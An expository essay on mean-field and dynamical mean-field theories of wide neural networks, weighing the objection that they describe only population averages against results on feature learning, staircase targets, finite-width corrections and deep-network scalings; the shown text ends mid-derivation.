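# Do mean-field and dynamical mean-field theories of neural networks only describe averages?

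## The charge of averaging and the networks it is aimed at

Mean-field theories of neural networks describe very large networks mathematically through the whole population of artificial neurons rather than through individual ones. The method comes from physics. When physicists cannot calculate every interaction among the particles of a magnet, they replace those interactions with one average field that each particle feels, and require that the particles, responding to that field, also produce it. In a neural network, the same method replaces the list of neurons with a probability distribution that gives how common each kind of neuron is. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) is the version that replaces many interacting neurons with one typical neuron, driven by statistics that the whole population must reproduce. For suitably scaled networks, these descriptions become exact as the number of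 neurons grows to infinity, and researchers use them to approximate large finite networks.

The complaint against these theories is that describing the population averages away what people most want to know about a trained network, the particular mechanisms inside it. Some theorists come close to agreeing. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that at infinite width one need only describe how the population evolves, and "we can ignore what each individual neuron is doing". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this individual behavior, reverse-engineering trained networks to find out what their parts do.

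### Gases, billiard balls and organisms

The dispute over averaging is older than deep learning. In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948) sorted scientific problems into three kinds. Problems of simplicity involve two variables, or at most three or four, and physics before 1900 mostly dealt with these. His example is a single ivory ball on a billiard table, whose path classical mechanics predicts very well. Predicting the paths of two or three balls is harder, and with ten or fifteen the labour becomes impracticable, although the theory still describes each collision equally well.

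Then Weaver imagined a huge table with millions of balls, and the problem became easier again. Nobody can trace one ball, but physicists can use statistical mechanics to calculate how many balls per second hit a given stretch of rail, or how far a ball travels on average between collisions. He called this disorganized complexity, in which very many variables each behave erratically but the system still has orderly average properties. A life insurance company can likewise estimate accurately how many customers will die this year without knowing when any particular customer will die.

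Averages suffice for a gas because the quantities people ask about are averages. Pressure is the combined effect of a huge number of molecular impacts on a wall, regardless of which molecule made which impact. The molecules move nearly independently, so their deviations from the average mostly cancel, and the relative size of the remaining fluctuation shrinks as one over the square root of their number. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so this fluctuation is below one part in a hundred billion. The ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles, therefore works for a balloon.

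Weaver attached the condition that the balls must be moving helter-skelter. If they start in a row parallel to one rail and all move off at right angles to the row on exactly parallel paths, they will never hit each other. Someone who knew only the number of balls and their average speed would wrongly predict a steady rate of collisions.

The remaining kind, organized complexity, covers problems where many factors form an interrelated whole, such as what a gene is, why one molecule is a poison and its mirror image harmless, or what sets the price of wheat. Weaver said explicitly that the number of variables does not set these problems apart, and he thought that the statistics of averages could not solve them. *The Pretence of Knowledge*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1974), adopts the distinction and argues that when the outcome depends on how the elements connect, a theory that lacks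 full information about each element can predict the general pattern that will form but not the particulars.

In Weaver's terms, the charge is that a trained neural network has as many parts as a gas but is organized like a living thing, and that mean-field theorists chose their method based only on the number of parts.

### What the theories describe

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that all read the same inputs, and its width, written N, is how many neurons it has. The simplest network worth the name has one hidden layer, and its output for an input x is

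$$f(x) = s\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)$$

Here $w_i$ stands for the incoming weights of neuron i, $a_i$ for its outgoing weight, and $\varphi$ for the nonlinear function. Nearly everything below depends on the factor s in front. Deeper networks feed the activations of one layer into the next.

A feature is a property of the input that the activations track, such as an edge at a certain angle in a picture. The word has no agreed formal definition, and Simon and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. A specialised neuron responds to one feature while most of its layer does not. A circuit is a set of neurons and their connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In language models, a circuit may also include attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

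Theorists more often work with the kernel, a table of similarities between inputs:

$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi(w_i\cdot x)\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x')$$

An entry of the kernel is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both inputs. Because the entry is a sum over the whole layer, the kernel alone does not determine which neurons those were. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter. It describes the population as a whole, it stops fluctuating as the width grows, and theorists compute the other quantities in the theory from it.

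Training usually means gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and a loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The computer works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues stress that the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the process, since its rules are all known.

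There is a second way to arrive at a trained network, which is easier to analyse. One assigns a prior probability to every setting of the weights, typically a bell curve for each weight, and multiplies it by a factor that falls as the loss rises:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)/T}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and T for a "temperature" that sets how much error to tolerate. The resulting distribution is the Bayesian posterior, and a Bayesian network is one whose weights are a random draw from it. Gradient descent with the right kind of added noise eventually samples from this distribution, so theorists use the posterior as a stand-in for long, noisy training. Real training matches it less closely because the noise depends on the weights and the data. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical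 Physics* that such a process need not settle into an equilibrium of this form.

### The lazy limit

The charge of averaging fits the best-known theory of infinitely wide networks very well. This theory sets s to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is a natural choice because a sum of N random terms has a size of about $\sqrt{N}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ therefore keeps the output of an untrained network about the same size however wide the layer is.

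In a layer of 10,000 neurons with weights of about size one, the factor s is 0.01. It also multiplies the gradient that each neuron's incoming weights receive, so a neuron moves by about 0.01 over a training run. This changes its contribution to the output by about 0.01 times 0.01, or one ten-thousandth. But gradient descent moves all 10,000 neurons in directions that reduce the error, so their contributions add up to a change of about one. The output therefore changes as much as it needs to while each neuron barely moves. In a wider layer each neuron moves still less, and at infinite width the hidden neurons stay where they were randomly initialized, which is why this is called the lazy limit.

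A network whose weights hardly move is well approximated by a straight-line expansion around its starting weights $\theta_0$, and training it amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of random features. All that matters about the architecture is then one fixed table, the neural tangent kernel:

$$K_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

This kernel is closely related to the one above, but uses gradients of the output in place of activations. If only the outgoing weights $a_i$ train, the two are identical, because the gradient with respect to $a_i$ is $\varphi(w_i\cdot x)/\sqrt{N}$, and summing the products over neurons gives K. The trained network predicts the output for a new input by combining the training labels according to how similar the new input is to the training inputs, and this measure of similarity is fixed before training.

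The lazy limit resembles Weaver's billiard table. The neurons have the same random distribution before and after training, none comes to specialise in anything, and an average over them describes the network completely. Theorists can predict the test error of linearized networks accurately, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models happens in a nearly linear regime. But they also report that the linearized theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs, and they say that feature learning, by any definition, requires at least that hidden activations change during training, which they do not in the lazy limit. Similarly, simply sending the width of a Bayesian network to infinity turns it into a Gaussian process, the Bayesian counterpart of a fixed-kernel method.

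Much of the low opinion of infinite-width theory seems to come from this limit. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a forum post written after a sceptical review of Simon and colleagues' paper, attributes most of that impression to the lazy line of work, which it calls beautiful but definitely not how neural networks learn.

### The mean-field limit

The alternative is to set s to 1/N, which makes the output a plain average of the neurons' contributions. An average over 10,000 neurons cannot shift by one unless the neurons themselves shift by about that much, so the tiny coordinated changes of the lazy limit are no longer enough. At the start, the random contributions cancel and the output is close to zero. During training the neurons have to move, and their distribution changes. Simon and colleagues compare the lazy limit to a metal under a small force, which bends it but leaves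 its internal structure intact, and the 1/N limit to a metal under a large force, which rearranges its atoms.

They also rerun an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference in a network of modest size. A "student" network of 200 neurons learns to copy a fixed "teacher" network of three neurons. The inputs have two coordinates, so each neuron's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a page. They multiply the student's output by a constant. When the constant is 0.1, the student's weights grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's neurons. When it is 30, the weights barely move, but the loss still falls. The width is 200 both times, so whether a network is lazy depends on how its output is scaled, not on its size alone.

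For a single hidden layer, the distribution of neurons obeys an equation similar to those physicists use for interacting particles, and dynamical mean-field theory extends the approach to deep networks. Huang and Deng, who match concepts in deep learning to concepts in statistical physics, describe the change from lazy to feature-learning networks as a transition from a "disordered" phase to a "structured" one. In Weaver's scheme, a method built for disorganized complexity should begin to fail at this transition.

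### Which average, and when a whole is only a sum

The charge of averaging concerns the kernel, which is an average over the neurons of a single network. People who argue about averaging in neural networks sometimes mean a different average. The loss is an average over data, so it can be low while the network fails badly on a few unusual inputs, but this is true of any theory or benchmark that scores a network by its mean error. Theorists also average over random initializations, that is, over many networks of one design trained from different random starts.

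Averaging one neuron over many training runs is different from averaging over all the neurons in one run, and mixing up the two causes confusion. Suppose that in every trained network half the neurons respond to curves and half to straight edges, and that the random initialization decides which do which. Averaged over a thousand training runs, neuron 17 responds at half strength to both, although no run produced such a neuron. A plot of all the neurons in a single run would show two separate groups. The mixed neuron comes from averaging over runs, so it doesn't show that the theory's own average blurs the groups.

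As for when an average over parts is enough, Weaver's row of balls shows that it can fail without giving a general way to tell. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, offers one. He starts from a distinction by the biologist Richard Levins between aggregate systems, whose properties are statistics of their parts, and composed systems such as an electronic circuit, where the wiring matters. On Wimsatt's account a property of a whole is a mere aggregate if it meets four conditions:

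- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
- Adding or removing parts changes the property only in amount.
- Taking the system apart and reassembling it leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass meets all the conditions. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, fails the last one because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately. Ideal amplifiers meet all the conditions when wired in series, but not when some are wired in parallel.

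Under this test, the output of a trained network with a single hidden layer and 1/N scaling is an aggregate of its neurons, if each neuron with all its weights counts as a part. Exchanging two neurons only reorders a sum, duplicating every neuron leaves the average unchanged, and one can average each half of the layer separately and then combine the halves. The neurons' contributions add, so the condition on cooperation also holds. The training process is not an aggregate, because it fails that last condition. The gradient that reaches each neuron depends on the error of the whole network, and so on what all the other neurons are doing.

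Whether a network counts as a mere aggregate also depends on how it is divided into parts, as Wimsatt says is generally the case. Exchanging the incoming weights of two neurons while leaving their outgoing weights in place changes the output. In a deeper network, a neuron matters only through what the next layer does with its activation, which makes the network more like the electronic circuit than the pile of mass. Wimsatt also warns that when a system looks like a mere aggregate, the reason is usually that nobody went back to check the idealizations, and this warning is relevant to infinite-width theories.

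### Five objections

The charge of averaging combines several objections, and answering one may not answer the others. The bluntest is the *frozen-feature objection* that infinite-width theories contain no feature learning because their hidden neurons never change from their random initialization.

Mean-field theories treat the neurons of a wide layer as independent draws from a distribution. The *independence objection* is that such theories cannot describe a circuit, because the neurons in a circuit cooperate.

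Critics who accept that the population changes during training can still raise the *kernel objection*, which is that these theories keep only averages over neurons and so miss what single neurons do.

The *few-neurons objection* is that a distribution over neurons can leave out a small group that a computation depends on. If twelve neurons in a layer of a million carry out some computation, they are 0.0012 percent of the layer, and their share goes to zero if the layer widens while they remain twelve. In that limit the distribution is the same with or without them, although deleting them would destroy the computation. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that circuits sit in small subsets of a network's components, so the case is plausible.

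The same researchers assume that most features are active on only a small fraction of inputs, which leads to the *rare-input objection*. A feature that the network needs for one input in a hundred thousand hardly affects the loss, so, according to the objection, the description omits it. In this objection, the average over data matters as much as the average over neurons.

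## A two-layer network whose neurons move like interacting particles

In 2018 several groups of theorists independently worked out the 1/N limit of a network with one hidden layer, called a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights, one entering the hidden neurons and one leaving them. They found that the neurons behave like a gas of particles whose density obeys a single equation. The derivation below follows *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018). *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) derives the equation through optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, also published versions.

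### The equation of motion

Let $u=(a,w)$ stand for all the weights of one neuron, and let $h(x;u)=a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)$ be its contribution to the output. With 1/N scaling the network is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x;u_i)\;\longrightarrow\;f_\rho(x)=\int h(x;u)\,\rho(u)\,du$$

where $\rho$ is the neuron distribution. For a finite network one can write $\rho$ as N spikes, each holding a share 1/N of the neurons, and then the integral equals the sum exactly. The approximation enters only when a smooth distribution replaces the spikes.

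Take the loss to be the squared error, and write E for an average over the data. Multiplying out the square gives

$$L=E[y^2]+\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i}V(u_i)+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}U(u_i,u_j)$$

with $V(u)=-E[y\,h(x;u)]$ and $U(u,u')=E[h(x;u)\,h(x;u')]$. V is low for a neuron whose contribution rises and falls with the correct answer y. U is large for two neurons that contribute the same thing on the same inputs, so it penalises duplication.

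Gradient descent moves each neuron against the slope of L. Differentiating with respect to $u_i$ produces a common factor 2/N, and a step size proportional to N cancels it. What remains is

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\nabla\Psi(u_i;\rho),\qquad \Psi(u;\rho)=V(u)+\int U(u,u')\,\rho(u')\,du'$$

Substituting the definitions of V and U into the potential $\Psi$ gives $E[(f_\rho(x)-y)\,h(x;u)]$, the correlation between the neuron's contribution and the error of the whole network. Each neuron therefore moves so that its contribution cancels more of the current error.

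To get from single neurons to the distribution, take any smooth function g(u) and follow its average over all the neurons. That average changes only because the neurons move, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int g\,\rho\,du=-\int \nabla g\cdot\nabla\Psi\;\rho\,du=\int g\;\nabla\!\cdot(\rho\nabla\Psi)\,du$$

where the last step is an integration by parts. Since this holds for every g, the distribution must satisfy

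$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla\Psi(u;\rho)\big)$$

This is the mean-field equation. It is a conservation law, so the density of neurons in a region of weight space changes only as neurons flow across the region's boundary. The loss falls at the rate $2\int|\nabla\Psi|^2\rho\,du$ along any solution, so it never rises. Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each fresh training example, follows this equation as the width grows and the step size shrinks.

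The width N does not appear in the equation. The distribution $\rho$ appears in both factors of the product, because $\rho$ determines $\Psi$ and $\Psi$ moves $\rho$. Training fails Wimsatt's condition on cooperation because of U. If U were zero, each neuron would move downhill on V independently of the others, and nothing would slow it down once the network had the right answer. At large N, the interaction through U makes each neuron respond to the error, to which all neurons contribute equally small amounts, rather than to any other neuron in particular.

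The loss is convex in $\rho$, so it has no false minima, but training can still fail because neurons move continuously and cannot jump. If they occupy two separate regions of weight space, the share in each region stays fixed for as long as the regions stay apart. Mei and colleagues built an example of this failure by training 800 neurons to tell apart points from two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads, using an activation function that dips before it rises. They started training from weights of two different typical sizes. One run reached a low error and the other got stuck at a high error, and the equation predicted both curves. Chizat and Bach proved that, for certain activations, including ReLU, $\varphi(z)=\max(z,0)$, and a starting distribution spread widely enough, if the flow converges, it reaches the lowest possible loss. They do not say how long this takes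 or how many neurons it needs.

### Four groups that multiply

A small example makes the equation easier to picture. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be +1 or −1, and let the target be their product. No single ReLU neuron can compute it. Four equal groups can, and a layer of 2,048 neurons has room for 512 in each:

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Input on which the group is active | Group's share of the output |
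|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +2 | (+1, +1) | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | +2 | (−1, −1) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | −2 | (+1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | (−1, +1) | −1 |

On the input (+1, +1), each neuron in the top group has activation 2 and outgoing weight 2, so it contributes 4. These neurons make up a quarter of the layer and the others have activation 0, so the average contribution is 1.

Deleting a single neuron changes the output by at most 4/2,048, or about 0.002, so someone who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that no neuron matters. But deleting all 512 neurons of a group makes the output zero on the input that group handles. The neuron distribution consists of four spikes, which give the entire mechanism, namely which input patterns the layer detects and with what sign it counts each. The layer's kernel contains less information. It equals 1 for each input with itself and 0 for every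 pair of different inputs, which would suit any labelling of the four inputs equally well.

The mean-field equation also explains where the groups come from. Start with random weights from a bell curve, whose distribution stays the same if one flips the sign of one incoming weight together with the outgoing weight. The equation preserves that symmetry, and it forces the output to be $c\,x_1x_2$ at all times, for some number c that starts at zero. For a neuron with incoming weights (p, q) and outgoing weight a, averaging over the four inputs gives

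$$\Psi=-(1-c)\,\frac{a}{4}\big(|p+q|-|p-q|\big)$$

The bracket is twice the smaller of |p| and |q|, with a plus sign if p and q have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. Suppose a neuron starts at (0.9, 0.2) with a = 0.5. The bracket depends only on the smaller weight, so 0.2 grows while 0.9 stays fixed. Once the two are equal, they grow together along the diagonal, towards the first group. If a neuron starts at (0.9, −0.2) with the same outgoing weight, its smaller weight moves up through zero and the neuron ends on the same diagonal. If its outgoing weight had started at 0.1, that weight would have reached zero first and turned negative, and the neuron would have joined the group at (1, −1).

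The other 2,047 neurons affect this one only through c, which is itself a quarter of the layer's average of a times the same bracket:

$$c=\int \frac{a}{4}\big(|p+q|-|p-q|\big)\,\rho\,du$$

As c approaches 1, the error disappears and the neurons all slow to a stop together. From a small random initialization, nearly all of them end up on one of the two diagonals, at different distances from the centre rather than gathering at exactly four points.

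### Neurons trained one at a time

If each neuron responds only to the error of the whole network, it should be possible to train neurons separately and still get the right population. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan tested this in *Mean field sequence* (2026). They trained a wide two-layer network with a bounded activation on a function of two input variables. When they plotted each neuron's two incoming weights as a point, the points formed a clover leaf. They then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons, each from its own random start, to do the task in combination with the background. The new neurons never interacted with one another, but when put together as a layer they formed the same clover leaf and had a very similar loss.

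The match depends on the choice of background. When Vaintrob and Greenspan used one closer to a Gaussian process, the separately trained neurons did not match it.

Mei and colleagues have a formula that describes this kind of agreement. They consider gradient descent with added noise of inverse temperature $\beta$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, and prove that the distribution settles at a unique $\rho_*$ satisfying

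$$\rho_*(u)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\Psi_\lambda(u;\rho_*)\big)$$

Here $\Psi_\lambda$ is the potential plus the penalty, and $Z$ normalizes the distribution. The right-hand side is the distribution of a single noisy neuron moving against a fixed background $\rho_*$. The left-hand side is that same background, so the equation holds only when the neuron's distribution matches the background it moves against.

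The experiment is limited as an answer to the independence objection, because the background came from neurons that had trained together, which gave the new neurons a finished solution to fit into. Vaintrob and Greenspan therefore tested whether the final population is consistent with itself, not whether isolated neurons could find the solution. Under the mean-field equation, isolated neurons could not find it, because the background has to change as the neurons learn. The equation does allow neurons to cooperate while remaining statistically independent, since each neuron depends on the others only through the shared error. The match was also judged by eye, in a problem with two inputs and one hidden layer. Deeper circuits, in which one layer has to use what another has computed, are a harder test.

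### Staircases

The frozen-feature objection already looks weak, because the velocity $-\nabla\Psi$ does not shrink as N grows. But neurons can move without learning anything useful, and a fixed kernel could also learn the product of two inputs when those are the only inputs. The difference between moving neurons and a fixed kernel appears when there are also many irrelevant inputs.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied inputs of d coordinates, each randomly +1 or −1, with a target that depends on only a few of them. The network does not know which. They compare two targets:

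$$z_1z_2z_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$$

Any method that fits a linear combination of fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either target. This includes every fixed-kernel method, and therefore the lazy limit. A two-layer network in the mean-field limit learns the sum, but not the lone product $z_1z_2z_3$, with a number of examples proportional to d. With 100 coordinates, ignoring constants, the network learns the sum from a hundred examples, while a fixed-feature method needs a million.

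Each hidden weight starts at order $1/\sqrt d$, so in the limit of large d the weights on the relevant coordinates start at zero. Early in training, when the output is still close to zero, the weight $w_i$ on coordinate i changes at the rate $a\,E[y\,\varphi'(w\cdot z)\,z_i]$. At the start $\varphi'$ is constant, so a weight can begin to grow only if its coordinate correlates with the target by itself. For the sum, that coordinate is $z_1$. Once the weight on $z_1$ is nonzero, $\varphi'$ varies with $z_1$, and the term $z_1z_2$ makes the weight on $z_2$ grow. Once both weights are nonzero, the term $z_1z_2z_3$ makes the weight on $z_3$ grow. For the lone product, no coordinate correlates with the target by itself, so in the limit the weights stay at zero.

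Abbe and colleagues call the general condition the merged-staircase property, which holds when the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. They prove that a target must have this property for the network to learn it from a number of examples proportional to d, and that the network learns almost every target that has it. The exceptions have special symmetries. For example, $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$ stays the same when one swaps coordinate 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. In the limit, the network then learns both halves identically and its error never reaches zero.

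They also simulated a four-step staircase with 100 coordinates and only 100 neurons. Over ten runs, the limiting equation predicted the test error closely until training finished, and the network learned the terms in order, from the single coordinate to the product of four.

This result shows that the frozen-feature objection is correct about the lazy limit but not about infinite width in general. In the 1/N limit the hidden weights move, which lets the network learn targets that no fixed kernel can learn from as few examples. The theorem covers only a narrow setting, with random binary inputs, a fresh batch of examples at each step, and the two sets of weights trained one after the other in the proof, but one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim.

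### How long a finite network follows the equation

A real network has finitely many neurons, and the question is how long it stays close to the limit. Theorists call the property that makes this possible propagation of chaos. The neurons start as independent draws from one distribution, and in a wide network they remain nearly independent draws from the moving distribution. Mei and colleagues bound the difference between network and limit by an expression that, leaving aside logarithms and the step size, behaves like

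$$C\,e^{Ct}\sqrt{D/N}$$

where D is the number of weights per neuron, t is training time and C is a constant. Width helps only through the square root, while time hurts exponentially. To keep the bound fixed, one has to multiply the width by the same factor for every additional unit of training time. They do not expect a better bound in general, because their theorem also covers training that is unstable. The bound that Abbe and colleagues use is worse, with t⁷ in the exponent.

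Staircase targets avoid the problem because they take a fixed training time, however large d is, but many other targets take a time that grows with d. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) start from the mean-field solution and calculate corrections of order 1/N. They expect these corrections to grow without limit over time, and use that growth to work out when a network leaves the mean-field regime.

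Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, asked whether slow targets really need exponentially many neurons. Their main example is a target that depends on a single hidden direction in d dimensions, in a way that gives almost no signal at first. A number k, the information exponent, measures how faint the signal is. If $\alpha$ is the overlap between a neuron's direction and the hidden one, then $\alpha$ starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ and grows roughly as

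$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\alpha^{k-1}$$

For k = 4 this takes a time proportional to d, and an exponential bound would call for a width exponential in d.

Differentiating the equation shows that a small gap $\delta$ between a neuron in the finite network and its copy in the infinite one grows at the rate $(k-1)\,\alpha^{k-2}\,\delta$. This is fast only when the neuron itself is moving fast. Dividing one equation by the other gives $d\delta/\delta=(k-1)\,d\alpha/\alpha$, so $\delta$ grows in proportion to $\alpha^{k-1}$. With d = 100 and k = 4, the overlap grows tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, and the gap grows a thousandfold. The factor by which the gap grows is a power of d rather than exponential in d.

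Errors can also spread between neurons. A neuron that leaves the starting region early could magnify its error and pass it to a neuron that leaves later, which would magnify it again. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the average influence of one neuron's error on the others is small. They also assume that neurons close to the right answer are pulled towards it and that the target has certain symmetries. Under these conditions they prove that a width that is a power of d is enough, but the power is very large. In the single-direction example the theorem requires at least $d^{13k}$ neurons, which for k = 4 and ten dimensions is 10⁵², more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

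Their simulations are a better guide to practice. They compared networks of various widths with a much wider one that shared their starting neurons. In every example, including ones that violate their assumptions, the squared difference in output fell at least as fast as 1/N. They looked for a target for which the approximation fails and did not find one.

They do describe cases in which the limit should fail. In one, the weights can grow without bound. With ReLU-like activations, a neuron that starts well aligned with the hidden direction can then grow until it dominates the output. For k = 4, the fraction of neurons aligned well enough to do this quickly is about $e^{-\sqrt d}$, or around one in 10⁴³ when d = 10,000. The infinite network contains such neurons, so it learns in a time of about $\sqrt d$, or 100, while any network that could exist has none and needs about 10,000. The limit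 fails here because it includes neurons that are too rare to occur, which is nearly the opposite of the objection that it averages rare neurons away.

Symmetric starting points cause a different problem, because two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. If their weights differ by a small amount $g$ and the symmetric state is unstable, the difference grows like $g\,e^{\lambda t}$, so it becomes noticeable after a time of about $\ln(1/g)/\lambda$. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a logarithmic law of this kind for the smallest possible case. In its simulations, the number of input dimensions mainly affects how long the two neurons take to separate, and the descent afterwards takes about the same time in any dimension.

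In a wide layer, the imbalance that breaks a symmetry can come from the random draw of the N starting neurons, in which case g is about $1/\sqrt N$ and the delay is $\ln N/(2\lambda)$. Going from ten thousand neurons to a million lengthens the delay by about $2.3/\lambda$, and an infinite network never leaves the symmetric state. The finite-width noise that the limit discards therefore determines when the network starts to learn and in which direction. Noise from other sources can also help a network escape. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites earlier proofs that plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past a series of saddle points, while gradient descent with random perturbations gets past them efficiently.

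Only some symmetries cause this delay. In the multiplication example, the distribution stays symmetric throughout without causing a delay, because each neuron starts off-centre and moves to its own diagonal. The delay arises when the population as a whole has to settle into one of several states related by the symmetry, or when the limit places all the neurons on the same symmetric point, as it does for the exceptional staircase $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$.

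### Does the function determine the features?

In *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, Xodarev (2025, revised May 2026) claims that, when the limit holds, the behaviour of a trained two-layer network determines the features in its neuron distribution. More precisely, the claim is that two distributions compute the same function exactly when their active neurons match, apart from changes that don't affect a neuron's contribution, such as certain sign flips. Xodarev also claims that after long training the active part of the distribution consists of a limited number of distinct features.

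The assumptions are strong. The activation must equal its Taylor series around every point, which excludes ReLU. Training must include noise and satisfy a technical condition that makes the noisy dynamics settle quickly, and the starting distribution must cover all of weight space. The claim about a limited number of features also requires a target that a few neurons can approximate well.

Even so, the uniqueness claim cannot hold for all neuron distributions. If every neuron in a layer has the same incoming weights, and half have outgoing weight 1 and half have outgoing weight 3, the layer computes the same function as one in which every outgoing weight is 2. No sign flip turns one layer into the other, so the theorem has to exclude such mixtures or count them as equivalent. Uniqueness also depends on the data. On the four inputs of the multiplication example, equal groups of neurons with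 incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and outgoing weights +4, +4, −4 and −4 also compute $x_1x_2$. This layer subtracts a constant from a detector for equal signs, whereas the earlier one detects each of the four patterns separately, so their neuron distributions differ.

Mei and colleagues also proved that noisy training ends in a smooth distribution, with some neurons everywhere in weight space, so a finite list of features can only describe an idealised part of it. Xodarev's result is therefore weak support for recovering a network's features from its behaviour alone. Recovering them from the distribution does not depend on that result, because one can read the groups directly from the weights in both versions of the multiplication network.

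## A deep network reduced to one typical neuron per layer

The mean-field equation for a two-layer network describes each neuron by its weights, which works because the number of weights per neuron doesn't depend on the layer's width. In a deep network, a neuron in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for every neuron in the first, so its number of weights grows with the width. To get a limit for deep networks, theorists had to find another description of a neuron and a new way to scale the hidden layers. The most obvious scaling gives a limit that does average out the individual neurons.

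### Middle layers that collapse

The obvious scaling uses the factor 1/N in every layer, so that each neuron receives an average over the layer below:

$$h_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{ji}\,\varphi(h_i)$$

Here $h_j$ is neuron j's preactivation, the sum it computes before applying the nonlinear function, and $W_{ji}$ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j. Suppose the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and size about one. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with activations of about one, the terms mostly cancel and sum to about 100, which the factor 1/N reduces to 0.01. Every neuron in the next layer therefore starts with a preactivation near zero, and the differences between neurons vanish as the width grows.

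*Modeling from Features* (Fang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives this calculation and proves that the differences stay negligible during training. Gradient descent changes $W_{ji}$ in proportion to the activation of neuron i times the gradient signal at neuron j, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to $h_j$. If all the neurons in the lower layer have the same activation, and all those in the upper layer have the same gradient signal, this product is the same for every pair. Training then changes every weight between the two layers by the same amount, so it creates no differences among the neurons in a layer.

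Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, proved that the collapse occurs in networks with at least four layers of weights. Almost all neurons in a middle layer compute the same function of the input throughout training. With one more layer, no penalty on the weights, and neurons that all start with the same bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its sum), the weights between two middle layers all shift by the same amount, so at width 1,000 training adds a single number to a million weights. The first and last hidden layers do not collapse, because each neuron in the first has its own weights from the input and each neuron in the last has its own weight to the output.

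*A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks* (Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura, 2019) proves a limit with the same structure for networks whose weights next to the input and output are frozen. The formula for the activations in a middle layer has no neuron index. Some weights near the two ends of the network depend on each other even in the limit, so the paper's basic unit is a path of weights from input to output.

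The criticism that mean-field theory describes only averages is correct for this limit. A middle layer contains only one kind of neuron, so it cannot contain both curve detectors and edge detectors. But this results from combining the 1/N factor with independent starting weights of a fixed size. Nguyen and Pham avoid it by correlating the starting weights, and they prove that networks of any depth can then reach the lowest possible loss, under assumptions about how training converges. Fang and colleagues avoid it with starting weights that grow as $\sqrt N$, which amounts to replacing 1/N by $1/\sqrt N$. They note that similar calculations underlie the usual way of initializing deep networks.

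### Dividing by the square root of the width

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, use the $1/\sqrt N$ scaling in the hidden layers and keep 1/N at the output:

$$h^{\ell+1}_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i}W^{\ell}_{ji}\,\varphi(h^{\ell}_i),\qquad f=\frac{1}{\gamma_0 N}\sum_i w_i\,\varphi(h^{L}_i)$$

The index $\ell$ numbers the hidden layers up to the last one, $L$, and the constant $\gamma_0$ is called the richness parameter. In the earlier example, the random sum of 100 now gives a preactivation of magnitude about one, positive for some neurons and negative for others, so the neurons of a middle layer differ from one another from the start.

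Because the output is still an average over neurons, the hidden neurons have to change during training, although each hidden weight barely moves. Following the gradient from the start of training to time t gives the learned part of a weight:

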